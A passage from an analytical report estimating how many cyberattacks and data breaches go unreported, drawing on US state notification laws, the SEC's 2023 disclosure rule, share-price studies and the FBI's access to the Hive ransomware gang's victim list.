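A risk-of-harm exemption was associated with 21% fewer reported breaches. Bisogni and colleagues conclude that companies use the exemption in about one in five breaches where it is available. Of the three significant effects, only this one clearly involves a company's decision not to report a breach, which the exemption makes legal.

Neither a cap on penalties nor a right for customers to sue made a clear difference. Bisogni and colleagues infer that companies care more about their reputation than about legal penalties. However, the regression compares what the statutes allow and doesn't account for how often they are enforced. *The Legal Position and Societal Effects of Security Breach Notification Laws* (Nieuwesteeg, 2013), based on a literature review and interviews with Dutch security managers and experts, found that sanctions do produce compliance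 when authorities enforce them. It also identified fear for reputation as a major reason for not reporting. Concern for reputation can therefore lead a company either to report a breach or to hide it, depending on how likely it thinks discovery is.

### How many breaches the weaker laws hid

Because the effects multiply, the model can estimate what would happen if a state changed its law. Take a state with the weakest combination, in which the attorney general publishes nothing, credit agencies receive no notice and companies enjoy the exemption. Moving it to the strictest combination would multiply its count by

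1.43 × 1.34 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 2.4

Its existing list would therefore show only about 41% of the breaches that the strictest law would reveal.

Many states already had one or two of the strict provisions, so the national effect is smaller. For 2015, Bisogni and colleagues counted 781 reported breaches and projected 1,264 if every state had published notices, required notice to credit agencies and abolished the exemption:

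1,264 − 781 = 483 additional breaches

483 ÷ 1,264 ≈ 38%

The paper gives the gap as 483 and, in the next sentence, as "more than 500" a year. Its totals support 483. It attributes most of the increase to publication and notice to credit agencies, which together add 46% to the 2015 count, while removing the exemption adds 17%.

The 38% covers only breaches that weak provisions kept off the list. It leaves out breaches that organisations never detected and those they illegally failed to report. If companies in every state reported only half of the breaches they had to, each state's list would be half as long as it should be, but the ratios between states would stay the same and the model would still project 1,264. The correct total would be 2,528, and the share hidden from the public would be 69%.

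Dutch figures suggest that 1,264 is far below the number of breaches that would be reported under a broader duty. According to Bisogni and colleagues, the Dutch authority received 2,300 reports in the first quarter of 2017 alone, from a country with about a twentieth of the US population. They attribute the high number to companies over-reporting as a precaution, since the authority did not publish the reports. That is probably part of the reason, and many Dutch reports concern a single misdirected letter. But similar incidents in the US are also breaches, and few of them appear on the ITRC's list.

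### Weaknesses in the design

The ITRC lists a breach under the state where the organisation has its headquarters, but the duty to notify depends on where the affected people live. A Texas retailer's breach counts towards the Texas total even if the retailer disclosed it because California's law required it to. Some national companies may also follow the strictest state's law everywhere to keep their procedures simple. Both problems make states with loose laws look more like states with strict ones, so the model's estimate of a provision's effect would usually be too low.

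How much this matters depends on how many breached organisations operate across state lines. *Fool Me Twice?* (Buckman, Hashim and colleagues, 2019) used the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list for 2005 to 2016 and found that 91.6% of breaches were at small and medium-sized businesses or local organisations such as hospitals and public schools. Only 4.6% of the firms had breaches in more than one state. So the headquarters is probably in the right state for most breaches, though even a small online shop can have customers across the country.

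Bisogni and colleagues tested for this problem by leaving out the sectors with the most multi-state companies. The table shows their regression coefficients converted into multipliers, with approximate 95% intervals.

| Provision | All sectors | Without finance | Without finance and business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general publishes | 1.43 (1.07–1.93) | 1.34 (1.01–1.77) | 1.28 (0.93–1.77) |
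| Credit agencies receive notice | 1.34 (1.11–1.61) | 1.28 (1.07–1.53) | 1.24 (1.01–1.53) |
| Risk-of-harm exemption | 0.79 (0.65–0.97) | 0.79 (0.65–0.96) | 1.02 (0.81–1.28) |

The effect of the risk-of-harm exemption disappears when finance and business are both excluded. That result is therefore not robust, although the paper calls its results robust because the direction of the coefficients does not change. The effect of publication also shrinks with both excluded and is no longer statistically significant, but the best estimate is still a 28% increase, and the smaller sample makes any effect harder to detect.

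The exemption's effect may disappear because medical providers, which account for 590 of the 835 breaches left in the smallest sample, have to follow the federal HIPAA rule whatever their state's law allows. A state exemption should matter most for ordinary businesses, and the paper's appendix has some evidence that it does. When the model lets each provision's effect vary by sector, the exemption is associated with about 49% fewer reported breaches in retail and other business.

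But the assumption of equal breach rates is also weakest for ordinary business. The sector includes both software companies and hairdressers, and states have them in different proportions. The model counts firms regardless of size, so a state with many large companies will seem to have a high breach rate per firm. California, one of the four states that published throughout, is home to many of the largest technology companies. Bisogni and colleagues tried adding crime rates, household income and the number of firms per head. These changed the results little, but none of them measures firm size. The exemption may therefore hide half of reportable business breaches or very few. If it hides none, the projection for 2015 falls to about 1,140, and the share hidden by weak provisions falls from 38% to 32%.

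### What happened to counts when states adopted their laws

A difference-in-differences design compares each state with itself over time and uses states that had not yet adopted a law to estimate what would have happened in the others without one. This is possible because states adopted their laws at different dates between 2003 and 2018. The design allows states to have different breach rates, but it assumes those rates would have moved in parallel without the laws.

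Two studies that used this approach to count breaches disagree. Nieuwesteeg analysed eight years of American data and attributed an increase in notifications of at least 50% to the laws. The total remained small, because fewer than 0.05% of American companies had notified a breach over that period. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (Vaaler and Greenwood, 2023) found no significant change, using 765 observations, one for each state and year, from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse list for 2005 to 2019. Its estimate corresponds to a 4% decrease, with a 95% interval from roughly a 24% decrease to a 21% increase, which excludes an increase of 50%.

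The choice of sources may explain some of the disagreement. Nieuwesteeg warns that parts of the database came from registers that list only officially notified breaches, which would exaggerate the increase. Vaaler and Greenwood name 14 states that began publishing breaches during their study period and acknowledge that this could inflate later counts. They repeated the analysis without breaches sourced from attorneys general and again found no significant change.

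The Clearinghouse list begins in 2005, when California's law was two years old and 11 more states were adopting theirs. Vaaler and Greenwood acknowledge that their method cannot measure the effect of these early and possibly most important laws. It measures how much the later laws added, when many national companies already had to notify customers in other states. A rise factor close to 1 therefore does not mean that companies had been reporting nearly everything before the first laws. The result fits the flat national count between 2005 and 2015.

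Vaaler and Greenwood conclude instead that the laws failed to reduce breaches. But the number of reported breaches could also stay the same if a law prevented some breaches and made companies disclose more of the rest. They consider it highly unlikely that the two effects would cancel out, particularly in states that began publishing notices years after passing their laws. This answers the objection well for publication, but less convincingly for companies' own decisions to notify, because the duty to notify begins on the same day as the incentive to prevent breaches.

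### Whether the laws reduced the number of breaches

To find out whether the true number of breaches changed, researchers need a measure that does not depend on companies' reports. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used identity theft complaints that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. People could complain whether or not their state had a notification law, so the data cover the periods before and after a law was adopted. The study found that adopting a law reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average between 2002 and 2009. A preprint by Romanosky and colleagues put the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% interval of 1.7% to 9.8%.

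The preprint divides the eight years into half-years, giving 800 observations for the 50 states, and compares changes in states that had just adopted a law with changes elsewhere. It also adjusts for income, unemployment, population, related credit laws and complaints about other kinds of fraud. The comparison would mislead if states had passed laws in response to a surge in identity theft, since complaints might then have fallen anyway. Romanosky and colleagues found that states with more identity theft did not pass their laws earlier or faster than others. The timing of the laws also seems to have been partly accidental. Joe Simitian, a co-author of California's law, attributed its passage to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures", among other things.

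A notification law might also prompt more people to complain, which would hide some of its benefit. Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting mentions of identity theft in two newspapers in each state, and the result held. The result was more sensitive to the period studied. Their 2008 version, with data only up to 2006, had found no significant effect.

The published abstract describes the 6.1% as a reduction in identity theft caused by data breaches. But the preprint's regression uses the logarithm of all reported identity thefts, including those that began with a stolen wallet, so its estimate is a percentage of the total. If the laws affected only thefts that began with a breach, those thefts must have fallen by much more. The preprint cites one survey in which 12% of identity thefts arose from dealings with companies and another in which 35% involved information that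 businesses controlled. A 6% fall in the total would then mean a fall in breach-related theft of

6 ÷ 35 ≈ 17% or 6 ÷ 12 = 50%

The larger figure is hard to believe, which suggests that the true effect lies towards the lower end of the interval.

Even a real fall in identity theft need not mean fewer breaches, because people who receive a letter can freeze their credit or close an account before their stolen data is misused. Many recipients seem not to act, however. Romanosky and colleagues mention that fewer than 10% of the people ChoicePoint notified took up its offer of free credit monitoring, and that in another study 44% of identity theft victims had ignored the letters they received. This makes it more plausible that companies improved their security, but the data cannot separate the two explanations.

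Later studies mostly find small effects on identity theft or none. Vaaler and Greenwood also find a decline from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the whole period to 2019. Bisogni and Asghari's *More Than a Suspect* (2020) found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft between 2005 and 2017. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) says it is "far from settled" whether the laws work.

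The results may be mixed partly because the laws contain provisions with opposite effects. Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, examined the provisions separately, using FTC data from 2000 onwards. The study used synthetic control, which compares each state after it adopts a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose identity theft had followed a similar path before then. The basic duty to notify reduced reported identity theft by roughly 3% to 5%, and a duty to notify state regulators reduced it by about 10%. This contrasts with the finding that telling an attorney general who does not publish leaves the public count unchanged. If both results are right, a confidential report can reduce harm without making more incidents visible.

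Kesari also found that identity theft reports rose by about 5% where states made companies disclose breaches the companies considered low-risk. People may stop paying attention when they receive too many letters. But since the data consist of complaints, the extra letters may also have led more people to check their accounts and report thefts they would otherwise have missed.

Two further studies looked at companies directly, and their results are more favourable to the laws. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* found that firms had significantly fewer breaches after notification laws took effect. Firms subject to the laws were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls, as one would expect if they were trying harder to prevent breaches. Buckman and colleagues followed 4,622 firms after a first breach and found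 that giving customers a right to sue reduced repeat breaches by up to half. The size of this effect is doubtful because they calculated it using 0.108 as the average number of repeat breaches per firm each year. That figure is the model's constant term, and the average in their data was 0.036. Firms that face lawsuits also have more reason to hide a second breach, and the study could count only breaches that became public.

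If the laws did prevent breaches, a before-and-after comparison of reports underestimates how much was hidden before. Australia's reports rose 7.1-fold, which implies that organisations had voluntarily reported 14% of breaches, assuming they all complied with the new duty. If the duty also reduced breaches by 17%, the share reported must have risen 8.6-fold, from about 12%. Even a reduction of half, the implausible upper figure from the identity theft calculation, would lower the estimated voluntary rate only to 7%.

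## What the SEC's 2023 rule revealed and what its threshold left out

State breach laws cover only personal data, so an attack that shuts down a factory without exposing anyone's records may never appear on an attorney general's list. The SEC's 2023 rule covers attacks whether or not they expose personal data, but it applies only to public companies, which have to report only the incidents they judge material. In the first year, 26 of the roughly 7,300 companies that file the SEC's domestic forms reported one. Material attacks may be that rare, companies may judge their own incidents leniently, or other laws may have already revealed most of the serious cases.

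### From discovery to filing

The rule defines an incident broadly, to include any unauthorised occurrence that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a company's information systems or the data in them. It covers systems that the company uses but does not own. A potential attack counts instead as a "threat", which companies describe only in general terms in their annual reports.

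A company that discovers an incident first investigates which systems the attackers reached, what they took and whether they still have access. It then has to decide whether the incident is material. Besides the reasonable-shareholder test, the SEC counts information as material if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" available to investors. Companies are supposed to resolve doubts in favour of investors. According to *Lessons Learned* (2025), the law firm Debevoise's review of the rule's first year, SEC staff told companies to consider harm to their reputation, their competitiveness and their relationships with customers and suppliers, as well as possible lawsuits and investigations, in addition to financial losses.

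A company has four business days to file after it decides that an incident is material. If a company detects an intrusion on Monday, March 3, 2025, and concludes on Wednesday, March 12 that it is material, the filing is due on Tuesday, March 18, eleven business days after detection. If the company instead concludes that the incident is immaterial, it does not have to file. A company that files before it knows all the required details must add them in an amendment within four business days of learning them. The US Attorney General can postpone the filing for up to 30 days, then for up to another 30, and in extraordinary national security cases for up to a further 60.

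Some companies have not worked out who should decide whether an incident is material. Flagstar Bancorp, a bank, suffered an attack in January 2021 that affected more than a million customers. The SEC later found that Flagstar's procedures did not specify which factors determined materiality, who should assess them or how to record the result. Flagstar disclosed the attack voluntarily, but in its first filing it said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer information. According to the SEC, the bank had learned the day before that the attackers had taken names, Social Security numbers and account balances. Flagstar settled in December 2024 for $3.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. A count of disclosures would include the first filing even though it omitted the theft.

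The legal risks also favour silence in doubtful cases. Under the rule, failing to file an Item 1.05 report does not in itself violate the main anti-fraud provision of securities law, and a company that files late does not lose the right to use a shorter form when it sells new securities. But a misleading report can lead to fraud claims. The SEC can still penalise a company for not filing, though as of May 2026 it had not brought a case specifically over a late or inadequate Item 1.05 report, according to ComplianceHub, a regulatory compliance website.

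### What companies disclosed before the rule

Before 2023, the SEC had only issued guidance, in 2011 and 2018, on how its general disclosure rules applied to cyberattacks. Some companies announced incidents on Form 8-K, and others used annual reports, press releases or their own websites. In adopting the rule, the SEC said companies "may be underreporting" incidents, citing the security company Bitdefender and an academic study of share prices by Amir, Levi and Livne. It did not estimate what share of incidents went undisclosed, and acknowledged that it did not know which of them the rule would lead companies to disclose.

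The SEC explained why companies might stay silent. Managers may hold back news that they expect to hurt the share price. Companies also tend to ignore how disclosure benefits others, such as customers who could protect themselves and competitors facing the same attackers. The SEC cited a study by Kamiya and others in which share prices fell by an average of 0.84%, relative to similar companies, in the three days after a company announced an attack. The average loss in the study was $495 million, but the companies had an average market value of $58.9 billion, so the figure is a poor guide to losses at a typical public company.

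The release also cites the research firm Audit Analytics, which found that public companies disclosed 28 breaches in 2011, 131 in 2020 and 188 in 2021. The count grew 6.7-fold in ten years, almost as much as Australia's did in a few months, even though the SEC had issued only guidance. More attacks, better detection, state laws and greater openness could each explain part of the American increase.

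Few of these disclosures took the form of a prompt announcement to investors. In 2022, 7,416 companies made 71,505 Form 8-K filings, and SEC staff found only 35 that reported a material cyber incident. Even "material" overstates it, because according to the release, some of that year's Form 8-K reports did not address materiality and others called the incident immaterial. Foreign companies listed in the United States, which use Form 6-K, made another 22 such filings. There were only 1,161 of these companies, so they reported incidents at about four times the rate of domestic ones. The difference may only reflect larger average company size, but counts based on Form 8-K alone leave these companies out.

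Disclosure was also slow. According to the Audit Analytics figures, companies in 2021 took an average of 42 days to discover a breach and then a median of 56 days to disclose it.

### Why published totals differ

Counts of disclosures under the new rule may refer to companies, incidents or filings. One company in Debevoise's review first disclosed an incident under Item 8.01, then filed under Item 1.05 after deciding it was material, and later amended that report to say the impact had been material. That one incident produced at least three filings. An attack on a software supplier can also lead several of its customers to file about the same incident. Debevoise counted 26 companies that had used Item 1.05 by early 2025. Half of them had also filed amendments, so the 26 companies made at least 39 filings.

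The counts also depend on the period they cover. Smaller companies did not have to comply until June 15, 2024, so the first-year figures include only about half a year of their reports. V.F. Corporation, a clothing company, filed under Item 1.05 on December 15, 2023, three days before the duty took effect for larger companies, so a count that starts with the duty could reasonably leave it out. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, starts in April 2024, so it misses most of the early Item 1.05 filings.

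| Count | Period | Unit | Item 1.05 | Other Form 8-K disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | 2022 | Filings | – | 35 |
| Debevoise | December 2023 – December 2024 | Companies | 26 | 34 |
| Greenberg Traurig | From April 2024 | Companies | 15 | 26 |
| ComplianceHub | December 2023 – May 2026 | Companies | 29 | 50 |

The last row comes from ComplianceHub's report on an update Debevoise published in May 2026. The report gives the total as 79 filings by 74 companies, but 79 is the sum of the two groups, 29 and 50, and five companies appear in both. The 79 therefore seems to count companies, including five counted twice, and the number of filings must be higher.

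The update shows only three more companies using Item 1.05 in the almost 17 months since Debevoise's earlier figures. Three companies had used both items by the end of 2024, so the number of different companies rose from 57 to 74, or about one new company a month, down from between four and five a month in 2024. A fall this steep is hard to accept from a second-hand report alone. Debevoise may have changed which filings it includes, and a company that discloses a second incident would not raise the total. But filings under Item 1.05 probably did fall, because five financial trade associations led by the American Bankers Association also say that these filings more than halved in 2025. In their letter, SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K (File No. CLL-15)* (2026), they interpret the drop as a sign that companies prefer the voluntary item.

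It is tempting to calculate a rise factor from the table. Under both items together, 57 companies disclosed incidents in roughly the first year, compared with 35 filings in 2022:

57 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.6

If compliance were full, a rise factor of 1.6 would imply that companies had voluntarily disclosed about 61% of reportable incidents before the rule. With half compliance, the share would be about 31%. Using only the 26 Item 1.05 companies would give a factor of 0.7, as if the rule had reduced disclosure. Neither calculation is reliable. The count from before the rule comes from a keyword search by SEC staff, and the later count comes from a law firm's tracker. Many companies had previously disclosed incidents in annual reports or press releases, so some of the increase on Form 8-K came from companies moving their announcements there. The formula also assumes that the law required all the later disclosures,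 but most were voluntary.

The rule's effect on speed is easier to see than its effect on the number of attacks disclosed. Among companies that used Item 1.05, the median time from detection to disclosure was 4.5 business days, according to Debevoise. In 2021, the median was 56 days, or about 40 business days if Audit Analytics counted calendar days. The two groups differ, since the later one includes only incidents that companies took seriously enough to report to investors. Even so, a ninefold difference suggests that investors now hear about some attacks much sooner.

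### How a staff statement moved disclosures

On May 21, 2024, Gerding issued a statement asking companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. The statement had a large effect on the Item 1.05 count, although it changed neither the rule's text nor the number of attacks. The table uses Debevoise's figures, with monthly rates calculated from the length of each period.

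| | Before the statement | After it, to the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies using Item 1.05 | 17 | 9 |
| Per month | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Companies using Item 8.01 | 6 | 28 |
| Per month | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Companies using both | 0 | 3 |
| Different companies per month | 4.6 | 4.6 |

The monthly rate of reports under Item 1.05, the compulsory item, fell by almost two-thirds, while the rate under the voluntary item nearly tripled. The number of different companies disclosing an incident each month stayed the same, so someone who counted only Item 1.05 reports would have wrongly concluded that disclosure had fallen sharply.

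The remaining Item 1.05 reports became more meaningful. Only two of the 17 companies that filed before the statement identified a material impact in their first report, compared with five of the nine that filed afterwards. The staff reinforced the message with 14 letters to companies between late May and late July 2024.

One letter went to AT&T, which had disclosed under Item 1.05 that hackers had stolen call and text message records for nearly all its customers. AT&T said it had not yet determined whether the theft was reasonably likely to have a material effect on its finances, so the staff asked why it had used the compulsory item. AT&T argued that an incident could be material without having any material impact to describe, and the staff disagreed. The exchange shows that the threshold is uncertain even for a large company with experienced lawyers. Because such letters respond to filings,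 the staff could use them to question a company's decision to file but not a decision not to file.

### Why so few companies file

The low total is surprising partly because the SEC had forecast about 200 affected Form 8-K filings a year. That is close to the 188 breaches that public companies disclosed in 2021, a figure the SEC also used in its release to argue that most companies would have nothing to report in a given year. If public companies disclosed about as many breaches in 2024, the 26 companies that used Item 1.05 equal about 14% of that number, and all 57 companies about 30%. These shares probably overstate the fraction of attacks that companies report to investors, because the 188 includes only breaches that became public. An outside count of all attacks on public companies would be a better denominator.

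The number of compulsory reports depends on two decisions after detection:

Item 1.05 reports = detected incidents × share judged material × share of those reported

In principle, the law requires companies to report every incident they judge material, but companies largely decide which incidents those are. Suppose the 188 breaches were all the incidents detected, and companies judged 26 of them (14%) material and reported all 26. If an impartial investor would have called the same 26 material, no material breach is missing. If the investor would have called those 26 and about as many others material (28% in total), half of the material breaches are missing, even though companies reported every incident they had judged material.

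Few attacks are probably material by the legal test. Only nine of the 26 companies ever identified a material impact, seven of them in their first report and two in amendments. The test also depends on the company's size. A $10 million loss from an attack is a fifth of the value of a company worth $50 million, but less than 0.02% of the value of the average company in the Kamiya study. Large companies can therefore suffer many costly attacks without having to report them to investors.

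The evidence that companies judge themselves leniently is weaker. Of the 50 companies that ComplianceHub lists as having disclosed an incident voluntarily, only five also filed under Item 1.05, which is compulsory for material incidents. Either most of these incidents were minor or companies avoided declaring them material, and ComplianceHub acknowledges both possibilities. The early filings suggest caution more than leniency, since 15 of the first 17 companies used the compulsory item without identifying a material impact in their first report. But these figures leave out any company that decided an attack was immaterial and disclosed nothing.

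The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee had suggested requiring companies to disclose the main factors behind their materiality decisions, but the final rule does not include this requirement. This requirement would have made the reported cases easier to judge, though outsiders would still have learned nothing about incidents that companies decided not to report.

Earlier laws probably explain much of the low count for breaches of personal data. Twenty of the 26 companies reported that attackers had accessed or taken data, and in many such cases state or health privacy law would already have required letters to the people affected. The SEC's rule may have made more difference for the other six, since investors might otherwise have learned of those attacks only from a delayed product, a customer or a later annual report. About 65% of the 26 reported disruption to their operations, and in 14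 cases the company's own response to the attack caused at least part of it. Disruption is harder to hide than data theft, so some of these incidents would have become public without the rule.

A high threshold and earlier disclosure laws could together explain a total this low without any concealment. Concealment could also have contributed, but the filings alone cannot show how much, because companies do not have to report their decisions that an incident falls below the threshold.

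### What a materiality test leaves out

Materiality measures importance to investors, which can differ greatly from importance to everyone else. The theft from AT&T affected nearly all its customers, but the company had not concluded that it would matter to its finances. If AT&T had decided that the theft was immaterial, the SEC's rule would not have required a report, no matter how much the records revealed about the people in them. The rule does not cover privately owned companies.

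The SEC originally proposed that companies disclose immaterial incidents that became material in combination. Companies objected that tracking them would be difficult, so the SEC dropped the proposal and instead defined an incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences." Ten break-ins by the same attacker might therefore count together, but ten unrelated break-ins caused by the same poor security practices probably would not. Near misses also fall outside the rule, because a company that stops an intruder before any harm occurs will rarely have anything material to report, even if it stopped the intruder only by luck.

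In their letter, SIFMA and the other trade associations ask the SEC to adopt the banking regulators' threshold if it keeps its separate rules on cyber risk. Under that test, an incident must have actually harmed a system or its data, and must also have materially disrupted a bank's operations or be reasonably likely to. A theft of customer records that leaves every service running might not qualify. Roughly nine of the 26 companies that used Item 1.05 reported no disruption. If the SEC applied a similar test to Item 1.05, those nine might no longer have to report, and the count could fall by about a third even if the number of attacks stayed the same.

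A lower threshold leads to more reports, as the rise in Dutch reports under the GDPR suggests. The SEC raised its threshold between proposal and adoption, so its count is closer to the number of attacks that companies believed their shareholders would want to know about, with some early over-reporting, than to the number of serious cyberattacks on American companies.

### The dispute over rescinding the rule

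The five associations petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to rescind Item 1.05 and repeated the request in April 2026. Besides the American Bankers Association and SIFMA, which represents securities firms and asset managers, they include groups for community banks and foreign banks. They mainly object to early publicity. Banks already face at least ten confidential federal reporting requirements for cyber incidents, and SIFMA argues that a public filing can alert attackers while the company and the government are still trying to contain the attack. Companies can ask for a delay, but they have to contact a federal agency and explain a developing incident within days. The letter calls this process burdensome, especially for smaller companies.

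The associations also say that criminals have used the rule for extortion by threatening to report victims to the SEC unless they pay. The threat should have little effect on a company that has already filed, but a company that has honestly concluded that an attack is immaterial may still fear an investigation. Filing early has other risks, because insurers and shareholders' lawyers may later use a company's incomplete first account against it.

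Finally, the associations argue in their letter that Item 1.05 is unnecessary because companies' move to Item 8.01 suggests they would keep investors informed without a special requirement. This is their least convincing argument, because companies made those voluntary filings while the mandatory rule was in force. ComplianceHub describes early use of Item 8.01 as a way to reduce the risk of an SEC case for missing the deadline. If that motive is common, voluntary disclosure would decline without Item 1.05. The associations themselves expect investors to receive "fewer but more meaningful reports" after rescission.

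The main investor-protection arguments for the rule date from the debate over its adoption. The SEC found that companies had continued to under-disclose incidents despite its guidance of 2011 and 2018, and the associations want to return to that guidance-based system. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, described the disclosures under that system as "scattered and unpredictable". Delayed disclosure also lets anyone who knows about an attack before the public does, including employees, suppliers and the attackers, sell the company's shares before the price falls.

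The SEC also argued that mandatory reporting makes a company's silence informative. Under a voluntary regime, investors cannot tell whether a company that reports no incidents had none or chose not to disclose them. Under the rule, the SEC wrote, silence should mean that the company has not known of a material incident for more than four business days. This overstates the rule's effect, because the four days start only when the company decides that an incident is material, which may be weeks after it learns of the attack. Unless the company is breaking the law or has permission to delay, its silence shows only that it had not made that decision more than four business days earlier.

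The SEC had already narrowed its proposal to reduce the risk of helping attackers. Companies describe an incident's effects and can leave out technical details that would help someone repeat it. Debevoise's figures also suggest that companies hurry for reasons besides the deadline. Nearly half filed within four business days of detecting the incident, although the four days allowed begin only when a company decides that the incident is material. Debevoise advises companies to take more time in most cases. Some may have filed quickly because they feared that the SEC would second-guess them, which would support the associations' complaint. Others may have done so because customers had already noticed that something was wrong.

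Confidential reports to regulators may do more than public filings to support the coordinated defence the associations want, but they would not replace the information investors lose if the SEC rescinds Item 1.05.

Item 1.05 remained in force in early December 2026. By December 2025, the SEC had published public comments on the petition, *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking*. Fenwick's *SEC Publishes Spring 2026 Reg Flex Agenda* (2026) reports that the SEC planned an October proposal to "rationalize disclosure practices". That project could take up the associations' request. A separate November proposal, the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), concerns executive pay and would not amend Item 106, which covers cybersecurity disclosures in companies' annual reports. A proposal to rescind Item 1.05 would not end the duty to report, because the SEC would first have to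 take public comments and adopt a final rule.

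## Estimates that do not rely on companies' own reports

All the counts so far rely on companies reporting attacks, whether voluntarily or because they had to. Finding unreported attacks requires evidence from others, such as a customer who noticed the theft, the gang that carried it out or the specialists who cleaned up afterwards. Surveys still rely on companies' answers, but a company has less to lose by telling an interviewer about an attack than by telling its shareholders.

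### Share prices and attacks that outsiders exposed

Researchers can use share prices to compare the attacks that companies admit with those they keep quiet. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, collected 276 attacks on 156 American public companies between 2010 and 2015, when companies had at most SEC guidance to follow. They sorted the attacks by how investors found out about them and compared each company's share price with the market.

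| How the attack became known | Attacks | Price change after 3 trading days | After 30 trading days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed it before outsiders did, or at the same time | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| The company knew and stayed silent, then an outsider exposed it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| An outsider exposed it and the company called it immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

An attack counted as withheld (the middle row) if the company had known about it for at least two days. For example, thieves took data on 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target in November 2013, and Target told shareholders three weeks later, after others had discovered the breach.

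Over the longer period, which the paper calls a month, withheld attacks cost shareholders about five times as much as disclosed ones. Amir and colleagues conclude that companies disclose mild attacks and hide severe ones. Withheld attacks were also worse on two other measures, but neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level. On a ten-point severity index, withheld attacks averaged 4.9 and disclosed ones 4.3. Companies' own damage estimates averaged 1.8% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.6% for disclosed ones, based on only 32 cases.

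To explain the pattern, they use a threshold model that the accounting scholar Ronald Dye published in 1985. Since a silent company might be hiding an attack, investors mark its shares down a little. A manager who knows of an attack compares that markdown with the loss that disclosure would cause. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that a silent company is hiding an attack, and hidden attacks cost 5% of a company's value on average. The markdown is 0.5%. A manager whose attack would take 0.3% off the share price does better by disclosing it, and one whose attack would take off 2% does better by keeping quiet. The break-even loss is the threshold:

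threshold = chance that a silent company is hiding an attack × average loss from hidden attacks

Amir and colleagues work backwards from share prices to find that chance. For the average hidden loss they use the 3.56% fall after outsiders exposed an attack. They cannot observe the threshold, but if disclosed losses lie evenly between zero and the threshold, it must be twice the average disclosed loss:

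2 × 0.72 ÷ 3.56 ≈ 40%

A company benefits from disclosing an attack only once investors see at least a 40% chance that it is hiding one. This figure is not the share of attacks that companies hide. If disclosed losses are not evenly distributed, the loss threshold for disclosure could be as low as the average disclosed loss, which would reduce the 40% to a minimum of 20%. Using companies' own damage estimates instead of share prices gives 69%.

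The 40% estimate is uncertain because the 0.72% fall behind it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Investors may punish the concealment as well as the damage. In the 38 cases where a company estimated the damage, withholding was associated with a further fall of 2.3% over the shorter period, after allowing for the damage. The paper also puts the probability at 99.7% for the most severe attacks, but that calculation adds the price effect of disclosing to the price effect of withholding, although no attack belongs to both groups. Without the addition, the formula gives an impossible 117%, so it clearly does not work for severe attacks.

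Selection bias is a bigger problem, because severe attacks are harder to keep secret. More customers notice fraud, and more people ask questions. Even if companies hid mild and severe attacks equally often, outsiders might find mainly the severe ones, and the exposed attacks would then look worse than the disclosed ones. Amir and colleagues try to correct for this with data from Verizon, which investigates breaches for clients. That may help with attacks that someone investigated privately, but not with those that nobody recorded.

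For the same reason, the data cannot show what share of attacks companies withheld. Excluding attacks that companies called immaterial, outsiders exposed 47 of the 190 known attacks, or 25%. The true share depends on how often outsiders find a withheld attack, which nobody knows. The table gives estimates under four assumptions about that rate.

| Withheld attacks that outsiders expose | Withheld attacks in total | Share of attacks that companies withheld |
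|---|---|---|
| All | 47 | 25% |
| Half | 94 | 40% |
| A quarter | 188 | 57% |
| A tenth | 470 | 77% |

Amir and colleagues think discovery is very unlikely, which would point to the lower rows. The share would be even higher if companies had known about some of the 86 "immaterial" attacks and played them down.

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, the researchers' own summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, states that companies usually justify their silence by calling attacks immaterial, but that the real reason is probably fear of the lawsuits that follow almost every disclosure. State law may have made some difference. Companies incorporated in states that required notice to the attorney general withheld 11.8% of their known attacks, compared with 19.0% for companies incorporated elsewhere. But the 11.8% is only six of 51 attacks, and a company's duty to notify depends on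 where the victims live, not on where it is incorporated.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Insider Trading and Disclosure* describes a later study in which the same researchers examined insiders' stock trades around 192 attacks from the same years, including 33 that companies had withheld. In those 33 cases, insiders sold unusually large amounts of stock after the attack and before investors learned of it. The sellers were top officers, the people most likely to know about the attack and to influence the decision to disclose it. Other insiders did not sell, and there was no significant insider trading before the 101 attacks that companies disclosed themselves. This makes sense, because insider trading is easier to identify when the sale comes just before a company's own announcement than when the news may never come out.

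The sample is only 33 cases, but the trades are evidence against the most innocent explanation for a delay, which is that the company was still working out what had happened. Insiders were also less likely to trade this way at companies incorporated in states with stricter disclosure laws.

### The victim list of a ransomware gang

Ransomware gangs, which encrypt victims' files and demand money for the key, know who their victims are, including those that pay and tell nobody. The FBI broke into the network of one gang, Hive, in late July 2022 and stayed there until it shut down the gang's systems in January 2023. According to the Justice Department, Hive had targeted more than 1,500 victims in over 80 countries. The Record's *We hacked the hackers* (2023) reports that agents reached the control panel Hive's operators used, which allowed them to identify victims and offer keys to more than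 1,300.

The FBI could then check the gang's victims against the reports it had received. Cynthia Kaiser, a deputy assistant director in its Cyber Division, said in a CyberScoop interview, *The FBI's Cynthia Kaiser on how the bureau fights ransomware* (2023), that "about 20% of those victims had reported or did report to the FBI." She said the bureau had always known about underreporting but had been unable to quantify it.

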